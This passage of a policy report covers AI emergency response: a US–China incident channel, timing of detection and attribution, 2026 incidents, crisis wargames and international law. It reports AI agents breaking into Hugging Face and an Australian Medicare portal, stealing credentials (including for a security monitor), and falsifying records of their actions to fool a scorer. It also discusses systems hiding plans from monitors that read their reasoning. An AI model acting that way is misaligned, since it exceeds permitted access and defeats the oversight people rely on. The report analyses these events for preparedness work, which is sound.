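The September texts give no start date for the channel and do not specify which incidents justify using it or what information the sender must share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Experts who spoke to VOA, the American international broadcaster, suggested different triggers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely one was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on incidents that badly hurt people or the economy, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing it to close.

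The choice of trigger affects how much time is left. An alert about unauthorised access could go out while an incident is still small, whereas an alert about a hospital shutdown comes after the first dangerous act, when the action window has already started. But alerts about unauthorised access would be far more frequent, and a recipient who gets one every week may stop reading them closely. The risk reduction centres solved this problem by making routine notices easy to recognise, and an AI channel could do the same with two grades of message.

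Plans for staffing the channel are just as vague. Triolo thought it would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in the countries' existing AI safety institutes or in new regulators. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, said that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. A duty officer would therefore need to be able to recognise such an incident at any hour and know whom to contact.

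The bigger gap is in what companies report to governments, because a government can't pass on what it doesn't know. Triolo said both governments would need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

The governments also haven't said what should happen after an alert. The recipient might be expected to acknowledge it, search its own networks, offer help or shut something down. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria and a common understanding of the response, a government could mistake a technical event for an attack. A speaker in a text published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy raises the same danger. Preventing that mistake is the strongest reason to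 have a channel, since Johnson's message about the *Liberty* served the same purpose.

### How much a perfect line would save

A hotline carries messages, but someone still has to decide and act. The worked example with a 48-hour action window, which again uses invented step times, gives a sense of how much this limits what a hotline can do.

| Step (invented hours) | Full chain | Instant line | Instant line, and the sender identifies its own system | As before, with a 12-hour decision |
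| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detect | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Attribute | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Notify | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Decide | 24 | 24 | 24 | 12 |
| Execute | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 92 | 86 | 56 | 44 |

Instant delivery saves only six hours, while a sender who says "this system is ours, and here is how to recognise it" saves thirty, because the recipient no longer has to investigate. Even then, the response misses the window unless both governments decide faster than they otherwise would. The value of a channel therefore depends much more on candour, which is what rivals find hardest, than on equipment.

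A government that tells a rival it has lost control of its best AI system also reveals that the system exists, roughly what the system can do, and that the country's defenders are busy. The rival could take advantage of this or even try sabotage. It may also suspect that the report is a trick, meant to excuse an attack already under way or to make it pause its own AI work.

The recipient has fairly good reason to believe an admission of this kind. Making one is embarrassing and damaging, so a government has little reason to invent it, and the admission can include technical details that the recipient can check, such as the addresses of the affected machines. Kyle Chan thinks cooperation might start with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, although he warns that distrust could hold back even that. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how well the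 two sides protect such information.

The fear of showing weakness is harder to address, and it will probably make the channel more reliable for late warnings than for early ones. While an incident is still inside one company's network, the government loses very little by saying nothing, even though a warning would be most useful then. Once the system has crossed the border and the other country can see the attack, silence starts to look hostile, and admitting the incident becomes the safer choice.

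A believable warning also has to reach the people who need it. Norway told Russia in December 1994 that it would soon launch a scientific rocket, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews. When they saw the rocket on 25 January 1995, they took it for a possible missile, and officers activated President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase.

### The states outside the group

A channel between two governments leaves out most of the people an AI emergency could harm. For example, according to OpenAI, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service in June 2026. A hotline between Washington and Beijing would have given Australia no information about this. Smaller countries may also have weaker cyber defences and fewer experts. A shutdown agreed by two governments could cut off cloud services that these countries' hospitals and banks depend on.

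Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that Trump has described the United States and China as the only leading players in AI. According to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman was asked on 28 September whether the bilateral dialogue was a sufficient framework for governing AI, and he answered that China wants the UN to remain the main channel. China gives up little by supporting the UN while the United States blocks any strong role for it, but one of the two members of this small group still did not defend the bilateral dialogue as sufficient.

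Some governments want a wider group. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to use his country's coming G20 presidency to agree a safety "pact" at a summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of reporting by Politico. One person familiar with the plan compared it to a coalition of the willing, and another said success would be a huge victory for middle powers. The pact would need American and Chinese approval, and few people know what it would contain. Because the summit is a year away, the pact could help prepare for a crisis but could not replace a direct line now.

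Defenders of the small group can reply that its members can pass their warnings on. If Beijing and Washington both know about an escaped system within an hour, they can tell other governments in the second hour, and waiting for a universal arrangement protects nobody in the meantime. The central banks offer a partial precedent. In 2008 the Fed chose fourteen partners for its swap lines and turned other countries away. In March 2020, twelve days after opening temporary swap lines, it opened a second facility that let most other central banks borrow dollars against their US government bonds. The wider group did get help, though later and on stricter terms.

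That reply works for warnings if the two governments commit to passing them on, but the September texts contain no such commitment. It works less well for decisions. A country that had no say in a shutdown has good reason to ask why it should keep its own data centres off, and the two governments need them to stay off. The exclusion objection is therefore practical as well as moral, because the group can start a shutdown without the other countries but would struggle to complete it.

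Open-weight models add to the problem because their developers publish the trained model, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it, and nobody can recall the copies. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Beijing has been courting other countries with open-source AI even while it talks to Washington about incidents. If a dangerous system were already public, switching off the large clusters in two countries would leave copies running on ordinary rented servers in dozens of others.

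The usual answer is that the most capable systems tend to appear first inside companies, and that a system needs a great deal of hardware to improve itself quickly or run in very large numbers. Both points favour the small group early in a fast takeoff, when the leading system exists only on a few clusters, but not once somebody publishes or steals a comparable model. A single server with eight high-end chips can already run many large open models, and such servers are for rent in countries that neither government controls.

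## The AI agent incidents of 2026: how long detection, attribution and notification took

In 2026, AI agents from at least four companies broke into other organisations' computers during training or testing. The worked example had to use invented times for detection, attribution and notification, but the dates of these incidents provide real ones. Some of the delays lasted months. None of the incidents was part of a fast takeoff.

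### Hugging Face: nine days to find the source

OpenAI's agents first extracted internal data from a production server at Hugging Face at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. OpenAI gives the time in its technical report of 26 August. The agents ran their first command there that afternoon, and in under 13 hours they went from one machine to administrator-level control across several groups of servers. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's own reconstruction, in which the last recovered action came at 14:14 on Monday 13 July. The break-in had lasted about 58 hours. (Accounts that give four and a half days start on 9 July, when the agents were still preparing from an outside server.)

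Hugging Face cut the agents' access on 13 July, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The company's monitoring system, which uses language models to separate real threats from routine noise, had flagged the intrusion. Detection therefore took two to three days, most of them over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

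When that disclosure came out on 16 July, Hugging Face knew that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but not which model it was or whose. It had already reported the attack to law enforcement, including the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Hugging Face's investigators used AI to go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. They lost some time because the commercial models they tried first refused to process real attack commands. They then switched to an open-weight model on their own machines. Other organisations can easily avoid this delay by choosing and testing such a model in advance.

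OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. (Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference.) On 19 July an alert at OpenAI led its staff to a different attack, in which agents were breaking into OpenAI's own research systems. The staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because of the break-in, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies then realised that they were probably investigating the same incident.

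Attribution therefore took about a day from OpenAI's alert, but seven days from Hugging Face's containment and nine from the first theft of data. It also depended on luck, because the alert that started OpenAI's investigation had nothing to do with Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone, the search for the source could have lasted much longer. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it identified the source, and published its first statement on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

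### Six weeks of earlier signs

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble well before the break-in. Its agents first reached the open internet without permission on 26 May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity around then. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm about agents scanning the research network. The staff on call traced the activity to a cyber evaluation and advised that it need not be stopped.

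A week later the agents' traffic overloaded an internal service that supplied them with software packages. This time the staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service. The staff shut it down, rebuilt it with new restrictions and let cyber evaluations resume on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet by 00:06 on 8 July.

OpenAI had 46 days of warning before the first theft of Hugging Face's data, counting from the sign somebody there saw on 26 May, or 14 days, counting from the alarm of 27 June. Either period would have been long enough for almost any of the crisis procedures examined so far. OpenAI did not use the time well because no one person knew all the relevant facts. The company concedes that its incident-response leaders did not know about the agents' shared message board or understand why it mattered, and that some early signals could have led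 to an earlier response.

This makes it harder to give detection time as a single number. The sensors raised an alert on 27 June, and responders correctly identified which evaluation was responsible, but they classified the activity as odd test behaviour rather than a security emergency. An international body that received the same alert would have had far less context for judging it, so alerting one sooner would not have helped unless somebody at the company had already understood what was happening.

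### Medicare: 84 days until the government knew

The Australian case was slower at every step. On 18 June, an OpenAI model was looking for figures on public spending on skin disease medicines in the state of Victoria, according to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*. The model bypassed access restrictions on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It then ran commands on the portal, read internal files and credentials, and saved its own files there. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records.

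The victim did not notice the access. OpenAI learned of it in August while reviewing old training incidents because of Hugging Face, and emailed a publicly listed address on 10 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Notification came 84 days after the access. OpenAI was unaware of the breach for 44 to 74 of those days and knew about it without notifying the victim for the remaining 10 to 40. The ranges are wide because the discovery is dated only to the month.

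Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had waited to speak to the people affected because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He said it had learned that it is better to give even partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Kwon also explained the delay by saying staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts.

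Emails and text messages cited in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that the message was also delayed within the Australian government. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in New York on 23 September, 13 days after the email. He said an investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

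OpenAI's notification has since become much faster. Kwon told the inquiry that the company now monitors models in real time during training, with an alarm for unintended contact with the internet. Kwon said this had let it warn the New South Wales government of another hack within 48 hours, down from 84 days. But the entire action window in the worked example is also 48 hours, so a warning that took that long would leave no time to decide on a response or carry it out.

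### The other companies

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September Google confirmed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test in May. The Insider's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare* counts Google as at least the fourth large developer to admit such a break-in in 2026, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Anthropic and Meta admitted theirs in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

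The timing suggests that one conspicuous incident made companies look for others. Their willingness to search is encouraging, but several break-ins might have stayed hidden for longer if Hugging Face had not gone public on 16 July.

Every delay in the table starts at the first known access. If only the month of an event is known, the table gives the range of possible delays.

| Incident and first access | Victim noticed | Developer knew | Government told | Public told |
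| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face, 11 July | 2 to 3 days | 9 days | Within 5 days, by the victim | 5 days by the victim, 10 by OpenAI |
| Medicare portal, 18 June | Did not notice | 44 to 74 days | 84 days | 97 days |
| Anthropic, three organisations, from April | Not established | Within 4 months | Not established | 3 to 4 months |
| Google, three companies, May | Not established | Within 5 months | Not established | 3 to 5 months |

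### Who stopped the agents

Hugging Face ended the intrusion into its systems a week before it knew where the agents came from. A victim can fix the vulnerability, cancel the stolen passwords and rebuild its machines without attributing the attack, so a first, defensive response does not always have to wait the 30 hours that the worked example allows for attribution.

Hugging Face cut off the attack but could not stop the agents themselves, which were still running at OpenAI and attacking other targets six days later. The attack on Hugging Face had also begun to fade before the company cut it off. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that many of the agents' runs had ended by the morning of 12 July, including those of every central coordinator the investigators identified. The three investigators come from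 METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

Only OpenAI could shut down the source, and its response on 19 July is the best available measure of how long it takes to act on an alarm. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In between, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and gained full control of an underlying server. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with that family of models by 23 July, but on 29 July it found one more version still in use. Finding that last version took ten days from the alert, even though OpenAI had complete legal authority over its own machines and every reason to hurry. A government ordering several companies to do the same would probably need longer.

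In the Medicare case, there is no sign that anybody stopped the agent. OpenAI found the record of the agent's actions at least six weeks after the access, too late for the government to do more than investigate and repair.

No international body had any known role in these incidents before they ended. Afterwards, Albanese raised the Medicare case at the UN General Assembly in September, the Security Council discussed loss of control the same week, and the UN's scientific panel on AI wrote a brief on the incidents. Hugging Face had reported to national law enforcement, and OpenAI wrote to Australia without going through another government or an international office.

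The Hugging Face attribution also had unusually good conditions. Both companies were American, they already had a business relationship, and each was willing to tell the other what it had found. Schneier says that if the model had come from a Chinese company, the result would have been an international crisis. The two companies might then have had no easy way to compare credentials, and Washington and Beijing had not yet begun their new AI dialogue. Attributing an attack between rival states would therefore typically take longer than nine days, unless the attacking side confessed.

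### How far these delays apply to an emergency

Two detailed timelines and two rough ones are too few for an average, and they are not a random sample. They probably understate how long detection takes, because they leave out incidents that nobody has found yet. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents and is still reviewing its tests back to November 2025. The review covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day. If it finds an old break-in, the detection delay will be longer than Medicare's.

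Most of what the public knows about OpenAI's detection also comes from OpenAI. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues looked at some earlier evidence, but OpenAI's own investigation was outside their scope and they did not see its report before publication. Outsiders have checked how the agents behaved much more thoroughly than why the company took until 20 July to recognise them. The Hugging Face disclosure independently confirms the dates on the victim's side, though.

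Delays in a real emergency might be shorter than in these cases for other reasons too. The Hugging Face agents were running in tests with normal safeguards switched off, and OpenAI believes that the monitoring it uses for its public products would have recognised their behaviour as unsafe. It also estimates that its current research monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate deserves some scepticism because OpenAI is judging its own system in hindsight, but the New South Wales warning suggests that the improvement is real. OpenAI now asks staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes of being paged that the alarm is false. If staff follow this rule, a delay like the five and a half hours on 19 July could fall to less than an hour.

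The last dates in each timeline don't show how long the companies were unaware of what had happened. OpenAI knew the main facts on 20 July but published its technical report 37 days later, after working with outside lawyers and the security firm CrowdStrike. Hugging Face published its technical timeline on 27 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), two weeks after it had cut off the agents. Careful investigation is useful, but in an emergency people would pass on rough findings long before it was finished. A fair estimate of the delay to a first warning would therefore leave out the August reports, but include the 10 to 40 days in which OpenAI knew about Medicare and waited, because the company was then deciding whether to send a warning at all.

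### Visible harm and hidden systems

None of the agents was attempting a takeover, and most did little visible damage. People would probably notice a seriously harmful event much faster. If an AI system shut down a hospital network, doctors would know within minutes.

The incidents partly support this. Agents that caused more disruption were detected sooner. The agents had administrator-level control of OpenAI's package service from 26 June, but responders discovered this only after the service crashed late on 4 July, when it took them less than a day. At Hugging Face, where the agents ran commands on 41 production servers, detection took days. The Medicare agent read statistics, broke nothing, and went unnoticed.

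But visible harm speeds up only detection. Hospital staff would know that their computers had failed, but not whether the cause was a criminal gang, a foreign state or an escaped AI system. Hugging Face still lacked the developer's name three days after it had cut off a very active attacker. If visible harm is the first alarm, responders have also lost all the time they had to act before it.

A capable system might still hide until it no longer needed to, as in the covert phase of Bostrom's takeover scenario. The Hugging Face evidence partly supports this. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents in their sample showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained successful, small-scale falsifications. The agents were trying to cheat on their test, and they falsified records to fool an automated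 scorer that they wrongly believed was checking how they had reached their answers. The investigators saw no case in which an agent's stated reason was to deceive people. The agents therefore had some of the skill needed to hide from investigators, but there is little evidence that they were trying to do so.

The agents also left their reasoning visible, and apparently had little interest in changing that part of the record. OpenAI's faster monitoring relies heavily on this written reasoning, which it reads along with the models' actions. It should catch systems like those of July 2026 much sooner, but it would be less reliable against a system that had learned to keep its plans out of its written reasoning. Detection might then depend again on somebody reviewing old logs, as it did with Medicare. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the three investigators called the Hugging Face attack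 a major warning shot and said it might be the last.

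## Crisis exercises: what players did under time pressure

No government had to choose a response in the 2026 incidents while the agents were still active. The nearest evidence on the decision step comes from exercises in which officials and experts play through an invented AI crisis. Most of these exercises simulate one government, with all the players in one room, so they show what officials lack much more clearly than they show how fast an international body could decide.

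### An attack with no known author

RAND runs a series of AI crisis games called Infinite Potential. A 2025 paper of the same name (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues) describes four runs of the Robot Insurgency scenario, which began in spring 2025. In each run, 11 to 14 people played the US president's most senior security advisers. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. One group was all officials, and nine of the twelve players in another were junior analysts.

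A run took two hours and had two turns. In the first, a cyberattack hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were under way worldwide, and nobody knew who was responsible. The second turn was set about a week later. Players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading through computer systems around the world and had begun to take over factories. The agents did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

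The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | What players wanted to do |
| --- | --- |
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first to head off Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI agent | Work with China at once to lock down networks |
| Unknown | Strengthen cyber defences, isolate suspect data centres and prepare to disable dangerous robots and vehicles |

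The responses to China and to a rogue AI are incompatible, because a government mobilising against China can hardly ask it for help on the same day. Before attribution was settled, players looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, similar to Hugging Face's first defences in July 2026.

Uncertainty about whether more attacks were coming also pushed players towards aggressive and disruptive measures. In a real crisis with little time to act, the danger that a government acts against the wrong party may therefore be greater than the danger that it acts too late.

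The players had as much trouble with execution. All four groups doubted that the United States could shut down vulnerable machines on a large scale. They did not know which systems were most at risk, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Some of the robots would also be imported, so the United States would need help from foreign companies. By the second turn, players were considering options ranging from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. Many thought an effective response might be almost impossible once the agents had spread so far.

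One group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised telecommunications as well. This is a serious problem for any plan that relies on a hotline, because even with a line and a contact at each end, two governments might have no reason to trust what they hear.

Smith and colleagues drew three main lessons: the government must be able to analyse AI systems and attribute attacks quickly, infrastructure must be able to survive an attack, and officials need a detailed plan before a crisis. The need for fast attribution may be even greater than the game suggests. The scenario gave players the correct attribution after a week, which is three and a half times the 48-hour action window in the worked example, and attribution in the real Hugging Face case took nine days.

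Attribution was also slow in games where the attacker was human. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report covers seven runs of its Societal Warfare games between June 2025 and April 2026, in which China exploited American anger about AI and then attacked AI infrastructure. Players struggled to tell protest, foreign influence and cyber intrusion apart in time to respond. They thought the United States and its allies could do better by attributing such campaigns jointly, but found the mechanisms for this lacking.

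Knowing who attacked doesn't guarantee a quick decision, though. Euromaidan Press' *Wargame reveals Germany would freeze as Russia seizes Lithuanian territory* (2026) describes a game with 16 former senior officials and security experts, in which Russia took Lithuanian territory within three days. The simulated German government first responded with sanctions and crisis preparations instead of military force. Alexander Gabuev of the Carnegie Russia Eurasia Center, who played President Putin, concluded that this response would not have been enough to defend NATO.

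### Three European cabinets

The closest thing to a multinational exercise in 2026 was a set of exercises held separately in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*).

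The crisis involved misuse of AI rather than loss of control over it. Criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model backed by the players' own government, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. The government had some influence over FlowGPT's developer but almost none over the open-weight model.

Officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time arguing about whether the attacks amounted to one. They also had no independent way to judge how dangerous FlowGPT was and had to rely on its developer, which had an interest in playing down the risk. Acting against the developer would have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company.

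The officials wanted international cooperation, but negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis. They disagreed about whether to share intelligence with only a few trusted partners or more widely, perhaps even with potential adversaries. Shamir and colleagues list multilateral frameworks "that can activate quickly" among their priorities for preparation.

This is the most direct judgement by serving officials on multilateral speed that any of these exercises produced. But each exercise involved only one country's cabinet, so the finding is better read as what experienced officials expect from negotiations with other governments than as a measure of how long those would take. The argument about thresholds is firmer evidence, because the players had it during the exercise.

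### Longer games about the AI race

Other games cover the lead-up to a crisis. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that published the AI 2027 scenario, has run its tabletop exercise more than 30 times. Each session lasts four hours and involves 8 to 14 people. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. The game starts in a fictional April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI system that programs better than any person, and China has stolen a copy.

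Most runs end with superintelligence. Governments sometimes do very little and leave power with the leading company. Cyberattacks occur in every run, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few runs end in a world war. The organisers have not said how often "sometimes" is, so readers can't estimate probabilities from these outcomes.

This evidence is also somewhat circular. More than a dozen earlier exercises helped shape the AI 2027 scenario, and the exercise now starts from that scenario. The organisers begin in April 2027 because they think major government intervention is unlikely before AI can automate research engineering. They may be right, but a game that begins after the early warning signs cannot test whether officials would have acted on them.

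In Intelligence Rising, which dates from 2018, teams play out the development of advanced AI over years, so the game offers little evidence about decisions made in hours. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on structured interviews with the game's three senior facilitators, who had overseen 43 games in four years. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues later published a journal version. The facilitators saw players repeatedly reach international agreements and then struggle to maintain them, and unexpected crises could dramatically change the course of a game.

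These are facilitators' recollections, not a systematic record of moves, but they suggest that players are willing to make agreements when they have years to do so. This fits the historical record, in which rivals have sometimes cooperated.

### American government and company exercises

The US government held its first tabletop exercise on AI security incidents in June 2024. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gathered more than 50 AI experts from government and industry at a Microsoft building in Virginia, according to HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise*. For four hours they worked through a cyber incident involving an AI-enabled system. SecurityWeek reported that one aim was to assess how well agencies, companies and international participants could share information.

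CISA ran a second exercise that autumn, and in January 2025 it published a playbook that tells companies what to report and how the agency will pass it on. This work was useful for the notification step, but companies share information under the playbook voluntarily. The exercise also simulated an attack on a system that uses AI, rather than an attack by an AI system that nobody controls.

*Responding to the Unknown*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, describes a simulation whose scenario was closer to loss of control. Players received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company. Signs of foreign interference followed, so they, like RAND's players, had to ask whether they were dealing with an accident or an enemy.

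Companies hold exercises too. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, which relays reporting by Axios, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and others are privately rehearsing for a rogue AI that attacks banks, telecommunications or utilities, and have considered how to explain such an incident to Congress afterwards. Hugging Face and OpenAI themselves ended the intrusions of July 2026, so company rehearsals may matter more than cabinet rehearsals in the first hours of an incident. But governments don't learn whom to call from rehearsals that companies hold in private.

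### International drills in older fields

In the IAEA's ConvEx-3 exercises, held every three to five years, governments respond to an invented nuclear emergency from their own emergency centres. The June 2025 exercise simulated an accident at Romania's Cernavodă nuclear power plant, lasted 36 hours, and involved more than 75 countries and ten international organisations.

Bulgaria and Moldova used the exercise to practise aligning their protective measures with Romania's. Governments had failed to do this in 2011, when Japan evacuated people within 20 kilometres of the Fukushima plant while the United States told its citizens to stay 80 kilometres away. Governments could also give contradictory advice in an AI emergency, with one telling hospitals to disconnect from a cloud provider and its neighbour telling them to stay online.

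In WHO's two-day Exercise Polaris in April 2025, fifteen countries and more than 350 health emergency specialists responded to a fictional virus, and each country activated its own emergency structure. NATO's STEADFAST DUEL exercise in October 2026 was much larger, with all 32 allies and about 8,000 participants, according to Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*.

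Participants in this type of drill mostly do their own jobs, with the contacts and equipment they would use in an emergency, so they can discover a wrong telephone number when nobody answers their message. In a tabletop game, a player can say "I call Beijing" and the facilitator moves on without testing whether the call would go through.

No multinational exercise on loss of control appears to have published its results, though the idea has at least reached ministers. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, AI Safety Asia (AISA, 2026) convened a discussion, rather than a drill, on how governments should respond to AI crises that cross borders at machine speed. The organisers had planned to give attendees a private memo of two to four pages, according to AISA's funding proposal.

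In a modest first drill, the United States and China could send test messages through their planned incident channel, and Australia could check whether an AI company's warning reaches the right official in less than the 13 days that passed between OpenAI's email and the prime minister's announcement. The messages would need clear labels. Eurasia Review warns that when AI tools summarise exercise material, a fictional report can lose its label and reach officers as fact. NORAD's 1979 false alarm began the same way, although no AI was involved. Mistaking a test message for a real one would be especially bad if the message were an admission that a country had lost control of its best AI system.

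### Whom players turned to

In the Robot Insurgency games, players first wanted AI companies to help them understand the agents, and network owners and manufacturers to help them isolate machines. All four groups also said that cooperation with China would be vital against a rogue AI, and that a back channel should exist beforehand because it would be hard to set one up in time during a crisis.

None of the capabilities or plans that Smith and colleagues list involves the United Nations or any other standing international body. The game's design may partly explain this, since it asked players to advise an American president and no one represented the Security Council. A game set in the Secretary-General's office would presumably produce more calls to ambassadors. The European officials did ask for multilateral arrangements, perhaps because their countries cannot settle such a crisis through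 direct talks with Beijing.

Players in several settings also wanted decisions made in advance. The Europeans asked for agreed escalation thresholds. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report, which covers another set of 26 games about the economic effects of AI, recommends emergency spending powers with a nearly automatic trigger, taking effect when job losses pass a set level. Players with very different problems made similar requests, although RAND designed both sets of games and asked players in similar ways what they lacked.

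### How far to trust a game

Exercises are good at exposing missing contacts and unclear authority. A single game is enough to reveal this kind of gap if an official who has run an agency says that it has no legal power to shut down a data centre. The economist Thomas Schelling, who ran games at RAND, observed that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them, but other players can suggest some of them. Games can also surprise their designers. RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), an interview with the researcher Yuna Wong, describes a game about autonomous weapons in East Asia. The designers had wondered whether robots might just destroy each other without anyone caring. Instead, the machines escalated in ways that players could not manage, and the first human deaths completely changed the mood.

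Exercises are a poor measure of how long decisions take. In Robot Insurgency, two hours of play represented a week of crisis, and the facilitator moved the group on when time ran out. Real advisers might take longer because they would have to consult lawyers and face the consequences, or they might move faster if people were dying. The games therefore provide no figure for the "decide" row of the response chain.

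The exercises also provide very little evidence about how an escaped AI system would behave, because the writers decide that. Smith and colleagues chose to emphasise loss of control while acknowledging that its form is unclear. The AI agents in their scenario spread everywhere within a week, which made containment look nearly hopeless. If the writers had confined the agents to three data centres, the same players might have finished the game confident that they could cope.

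The best way to reduce this influence is to change one part of the exercise at a time. Smith and colleagues planned to run the scenario again with players who could attribute the attack quickly, and to give later groups a ready-made response plan to criticise. If players still hesitated after attributing the attack quickly, the obstacle would be a lack of authority or nerve, which better forensics would not fix. Adding a second group in another room to play the Chinese leadership, with a real communication line between the rooms, would test the assumption that all four groups made about Beijing's help.

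## International law on acting alone against a cross-border AI threat

A government could complete every step of its own response chain in time and still find that the machines it has to stop are in another country. Suppose an uncontrolled AI system running in commercial data centres in state B is disrupting the power grid and hospital computers in state A, and patients have died. B's government knows about this and hasn't refused, but twelve hours after A first asked for help, B's officials are still arguing with the company about what to switch off.

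A has few legal problems at home. *Cyber Warfare* (2019) summarises the *Tallinn Manual*, a non-binding statement of how existing law applies to cyber operations, which experts wrote at the invitation of a NATO-accredited centre. The manual's first rule is that a state may control the cyber infrastructure and activities in its own territory. A may therefore disconnect itself from B's networks, although that won't help much if A's hospitals depend on B's cloud services.

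A could stop the machines by bombing the data centres or by breaking into them remotely and shutting them down. Bombing is clearly a use of force, which Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids unless an exception applies. The legal status of a remote shutdown is less clear. The United Kingdom said in 2018 that it saw no separate rule against violating another state's sovereignty in cyberspace. On that view, a light intrusion that does not coerce B might need no legal justification. France took nearly the opposite view in 2019. Most governments that have published a position accept that such a rule exists, so A should assume that it needs a legal justification for either option.

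### Permission from B

The simplest legal ground for state A to act against an AI system in state B is B's consent. Under the 2001 articles on state responsibility by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, valid consent makes an act lawful within the limits of that consent. Courts treat much of the articles as a statement of customary law. If B let A's engineers into named servers for six hours to stop the system, they would have no right to copy the model. The consent must come from somebody entitled to speak for B. A data-centre manager can switch off the company's own machines but cannot authorise a foreign military to do it.

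States can also consent in advance. Starting in 2004, the United States signed agreements with Liberia, Panama and other countries that register many ships, so that it could board vessels suspected of carrying weapons of mass destruction. Liberia can refuse a request, but if it acknowledges one and then does not respond within two hours, the United States may treat the silence as permission.

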